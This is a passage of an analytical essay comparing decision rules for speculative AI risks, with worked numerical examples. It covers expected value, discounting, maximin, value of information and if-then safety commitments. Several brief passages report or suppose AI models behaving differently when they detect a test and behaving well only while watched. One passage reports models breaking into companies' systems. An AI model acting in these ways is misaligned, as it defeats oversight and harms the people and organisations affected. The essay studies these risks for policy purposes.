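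10 + 5² ÷ (5² + 2²) × (15 − 10) ≈ 14.3

For the AI project, it gives:

10 + 5² ÷ (5² + 20²) × (40 − 10) ≈ 11.8

Nets now rank first, and the AI project would overtake them only if the staff could reduce the standard deviation of its error from 20 to about 12. *Error adjusted expected value* (2011) uses Karnofsky's analysis to defend the intuition that a rough guess at the risk from a frightening future technology should count for less than the same probability of an asteroid impact.

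Ord pointed out in a comment on Karnofsky's post that adjusting estimates with a prior is still a way of maximising expected value, and that Karnofsky was really objecting to the use of raw estimates. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a stranger makes an extravagant threat to extort a few dollars, and the likely error is as large as the claim. If the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claim worth X has an adjusted value of X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001, so larger claims count for less. Ord replied that a normal distribution is the wrong prior for such cases.

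A normal distribution gives almost no probability to values far from the average. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) explains that when a normal prior conflicts with a normally distributed estimate, the result falls between the two and may fit neither. A prior with a heavier tail allows for occasional extreme values. For example, a few wars and pandemics account for a large share of all deaths from such events.

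Suppose that four in five projects follow the original prior. The rest also average 10 but have a standard deviation of 50, so a few do enormous good and others do serious harm. The estimate for the AI project is too rough to show which group it belongs to, and the chance that it belongs to the more varied group stays at about 19 per cent. If it does, its adjusted value is 35.9 instead of 11.8. The overall value is:

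0.81 × 11.8 + 0.19 × 35.9 ≈ 16.4

The figure for nets stays at 14.3, so the AI project ranks first again. Discounting still requires judgement, because the staff must decide how often a project turns out to be extraordinary.

More evidence could also change the order. GiveWell gives more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. If four independent studies each estimated 40 lives for the AI project, with an error of 20, their average would have an error of only 10. Even with the original prior, the project's estimate would then be 16 lives, enough to rank it above nets. But arguments about AI risk often share assumptions, and four versions of the same argument reduce the error little more than one does.

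Not every credence about a speculative risk needs this discount. Garfinkel's unstudied danger ranks first at 10 per cent because nobody has been able to rule it out, and that figure may need no correction. If people gave 100 dangers a credence of 10 per cent and ten turned out to be real, the credences would be right on average. A raw estimate does need the discount, because it ignores how rare extreme values are. Discounting a credence that already accounts for this rarity counts the same prior twice.

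It is often unclear whether an expert has already lowered an estimate to allow for weak arguments, as Ord may have done with his 10 per cent. But experts' estimates clearly contain large errors. titotal cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in 10. These estimates can't all be close to the truth, so anyone who picks the most alarming one is likely to pick a large overestimate.

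### Caution when nobody knows the odds

If the staff cannot justify any prior, they may prefer a rule that depends less on probabilities. They could, for example, act on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that Berger and Bosetti found among policymakers. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly argues that people should be more hesitant to act on a probability when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it.

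Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, could favour either nets or AI safety work, just as it could lead officials either to regulate or not to. Nets offer the more certain return on a donation, and Thorstad lists ambiguity aversion among the possible reasons not to gamble on preventing existential catastrophe. But AI safety work might make humanity's survival more certain.

Under maximin, a stricter rule, people choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. Suppose a possible disaster would cost 1,000 and a precaution costing 60 would prevent it. Maximin requires the precaution, because the worst outcome is a loss of 60 with it and 1,000 without it. Someone maximising expected value would pay for it only if the chance of disaster were above 6 per cent. Under maximin the chance doesn't matter, so a person would pay 999 to avoid a one in a billion chance of losing 1,000. Governments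 cannot follow this rule. As *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, they don't worry much about alien invasion, although its worst outcome would also be extinction.

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version of the precautionary principle. It says that countries should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Countries must still consider costs under this version. Stricter versions require anyone who wants to do something that might be dangerous to prove first that it is safe.

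The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to stricter versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because precautions carry risks too. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which also kills people. In 1976, some people became seriously ill or died after receiving a swine flu vaccine given as a precaution. If every option could cause serious harm, a rule that forbids anything potentially harmful also forbids the precaution.

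A long pause in AI development could likewise delay medical treatments or allow a less careful country to take the lead. A person using maximin must then compare one possible catastrophe with another, and the rule cannot rank them if both end in extinction. Sunstein did accept a narrower form of precaution for the most serious risks. Precaution is easiest to defend when the disaster would be irreversible, there is some positive reason to expect it, and the precaution carries no comparable danger.

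### Acting now or studying first

None of these rules requires the charity to decide today. Suppose that the disaster costing 1,000 has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that the precaution still costs 60. Acting now is worth:

0.1 × 1,000 − 60 = 40

Now suppose that researchers can find out immediately, at no cost, whether the disaster is coming. There is a 90 per cent chance that it isn't, in which case nobody pays for the precaution. Studying first is worth:

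0.1 × (1,000 − 60) = 94

The difference of 54 is the value of information, meaning how much better the decision is expected to turn out if someone studies the question first. A government should be willing to pay up to that amount for the study.

Real studies take time, and waiting may let the problem grow. If the delay means that the precaution can prevent only 30 per cent of the loss, studying first is worth:

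0.1 × (300 − 60) = 24

In that case, acting now is better, although there is a 90 per cent chance that the precaution will prove unnecessary. Studying first is better in this example only if at least 46 per cent of the loss can still be prevented after the study.

Studies can also be wrong. Suppose this one gives a positive result for 80 per cent of real dangers and 10 per cent of false ones. If it caused no delay, it would be worth 70 instead of 94, because it would miss some disasters and lead to some unnecessary spending. Studying first is then worthwhile only if at least 63 per cent of the loss can still be prevented afterwards.

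People who disagree about AI policy may disagree about how much time there will be to respond, as well as about how likely harm is. Two officials could both put the risk at 10 per cent, but one might expect a series of small accidents that leaves plenty of time, while the other expects the first serious failure to be irreversible. The evidence dilemma is harder for the second official. Estimating the probability more precisely would not settle their disagreement, so they should also study how quickly people could respond.

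The charity can use the same reasoning to decide how much to spend on research. A perfect study of the AI project would let the staff fund it only if it is better than nets. Under the original prior, this would raise the expected result from 14.3 to 15.2 lives per $100,000, so they should spend up to about 6 per cent of their budget on the study. Under the heavy-tailed prior, they should spend up to about 16 per cent, because the project might be far better than it looks. The case for research is therefore strongest when a problem has a real chance of being enormous.

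People can sometimes learn about an option by trying it. A commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* described an algorithm for choosing between gambling machines. It picks the machine with the highest plausible payout, rather than the highest average, and finds good machines faster than more cautious methods. If the staff treated results up to two standard deviations above the estimate as plausible, they would compare 80 lives for the AI project with 19 for nets and try the AI project. Garfinkel replied that learning about a risk and reducing it are often separate. A charity could fund AI safety work for years without finding out whether it had prevented anything, so it should not assume that spending on a problem will reveal how serious it is.

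### Should demonstrated harms and benefits come first?

Some people would avoid these calculations by giving priority to whatever has already happened. Harsimony (2026) proposes in *Prioritize real benefits over speculative harms* that society should by default allow anything with clear benefits and only conjectural harms. Driverless cars, for example, are popular and safer than human drivers, while worries about extra congestion or terrorism are speculative. Harsimony would likewise let AI development continue and reconsider once concrete harms appear.

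Waiting is often sensible. If driverless taxis cause congestion, a city can charge them for using busy roads, so almost all of the loss can still be prevented later. But the rule does not address harms that cannot be undone. Harsimony notes that none of the most dramatic AI scenarios can have happened yet, because nobody would be around to write about them, and concedes that some risks may be too great for a rule of thumb.

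CFCs are a useful test of Harsimony's rule, which would have left them unregulated until scientists discovered the ozone hole. The main treaty came only after that discovery. The delay was harmful but not disastrous, because the damage was slow and could be reversed.

Harsimony also considers the opposite rule, which puts concrete harms ahead of speculative benefits. That rule would have stopped the Wright brothers, who risked their lives for an aircraft that might never have been useful. This is a good objection to a general rule against new technology, but a weaker defence of AI, because the Wrights mainly endangered themselves.

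Others want governments to put present harms first. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides AI risks into observable ones, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. Like AlgorithmWatch, El Louadi thinks focusing on speculative risks draws money away from addressing present harms. El Louadi adds that this focus helps large companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and makes people accept present harms in order to avoid a future one.

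The two groups are less distinct than this suggests. El Louadi's table gives "300M+ jobs at risk" as the current impact of AI on labour, but that is a forecast of job losses, not a count of observed ones. The table also lists no observed cases of misalignment in superintelligent systems, and there are still none because nobody has built such a system. Since the table was published, however, models have broken into real companies' systems, and Anthropic classed its own models' behaviour in those incidents as misaligned. Priorities based on what people have observed can therefore change within a year.

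El Louadi also argues that 60 years without self-improving AI should make people more sceptical of catastrophe, but it should do so only to the extent that they expected such systems by now. For most of that time no machine could do AI research, so even someone sure that self-improving AI would eventually arrive would not have expected it then.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes a better case for putting documented problems first. Its author would not fund AI work based on stories, improvised models and intuition. When a commenter objected that doing nothing is also a decision, the author replied that a funder who rejects AI work can spend the money on another problem where evidence shows that it helps. Money spent on speculative work is not available for such problems, and a funder should include that cost in any comparison.

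The commenter answered that good evidence about one option does not settle how it compares with another. The charity may know almost exactly how many lives nets save and still have no idea whether the AI project would save more. The commenter agreed that funders should discount uncertain estimates, and thought that many advocates of AI safety fail to do so, but the discount can be large or small, and either option could still come out ahead. Always putting documented problems first amounts to discounting speculative ones completely, which is too much unless there is no good reason to believe in them.

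### What this favours in AI safety

Three kinds of AI policy do very differently under the four rules.

| Rule | Testing and incident reporting | Safeguards that also reduce present harms | Costly restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates at face value | Worthwhile if the results could change a decision | Worthwhile if the combined benefits exceed the cost | Depends on whose probability the government uses |
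| Discounting noisy estimates | Worthwhile, because it reduces the noise | Often worthwhile, because part of the benefit is well measured | Hard to justify without a heavy-tailed prior or more evidence |
| Maximin | Little guidance | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, unless the restriction could cause an equal disaster |
| Value of information | Usually the best first step | Worthwhile while research continues | Worthwhile early only if waiting would make prevention much harder |

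Testing and incident reporting usually cost little compared with the decisions they inform, but they are valuable only if someone would act differently depending on the results. If a government would pass the same law after a clean record as after 50 near misses, counting them does not help it make that decision. The most useful measurements address points of disagreement, such as whether models behave differently when they classify a situation as real use rather than a test, and whether companies can stop a system that is already causing damage.

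Some safeguards are justified largely by harms that already occur. Suppose that isolating AI systems properly during tests costs the industry $100 million a year and prevents $80 million of ordinary hacking damage. The safeguard then needs to prevent only another $20 million a year in expected catastrophic losses. If a catastrophe would cost $300 billion, the safeguard breaks even by lowering the annual probability of one by 1 in 15,000. Without the ordinary benefits, it would have to lower the probability by 1 in 3,000. A sceptic and a pessimist about extinction could therefore both support the safeguard.

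Even *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* supports measures of this kind. Finland has a long-standing policy of keeping essential services running in any crisis, which now covers digital threats. The paper approves of countries preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of such general planning, because doing so costs little and could matter a great deal in an emergency.

This approach has limits. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps against both careless customers and bioterrorists, but a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people may do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. Funders who support only measures with present benefits will neglect work that matters only for more capable systems, such as detecting a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

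The rules differ most on restrictions that require large sacrifices, such as a ban on training more powerful models. Someone who takes Ord's estimate at face value might accept very large sacrifices, but someone who discounts it heavily would not. Answering three questions would help them more than another survey of probabilities: how much of the harm people could still prevent if they waited a year, whether governments could lift the restriction if the danger proved small, and whether it would reduce the total risk or move development to places with weaker safeguards. A temporary, narrow restriction needs less evidence than a permanent, general one.

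### Commitments that depend on a trigger

AI companies have made if-then commitments to try to avoid choosing between early restrictions and waiting. A company promises to put specified safeguards in place if its models reach a specified level of danger, and to delay training or release if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic was following such a commitment when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

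People with very different credences can agree to such a promise. Somebody who thinks dangerous models are decades away expects it to cost little, while somebody who expects them next year thinks it will soon take effect. The promise can also preserve time. Suppose that preparing the safeguards in advance costs 5, and means that people can still prevent 90 per cent of the loss of 1,000 once a test reveals the danger. If the test is reliable, this plan is worth:

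0.1 × (900 − 60) − 5 = 79

That is much better than acting immediately, which was worth 40, or studying first with a long delay, which was worth 24. But if the test misses half of the real dangers, the plan's value drops to 37, slightly less than acting immediately. The value of an if-then commitment therefore depends on how reliably its test catches real dangers. This is a serious weakness for AI, because a model may detect a test and behave differently, and because abilities can improve between tests.

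A company can allow for this by setting the trigger below the level it considers dangerous, or by acting on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

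Acting on an expectation makes sense if the safeguards take longer to build than the next model. If Anthropic had waited until it had measured the full acceleration, the systems it needed to control might already have been doing much of its research. The company in effect treated a speculative risk as sufficient reason to act. Under most of the laws and policies in California's debate, such a risk could justify only modest measures.

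A threshold based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check, because METR can repeat a test of a model's abilities but not Anthropic's judgement about models that do not exist yet. The flexibility that let Anthropic act early could also let a less cautious company decide that it expected nothing unusual. A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive. Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring companies to publish the forecasts behind such decisions, the resulting safeguards, and the results that would change their minds.
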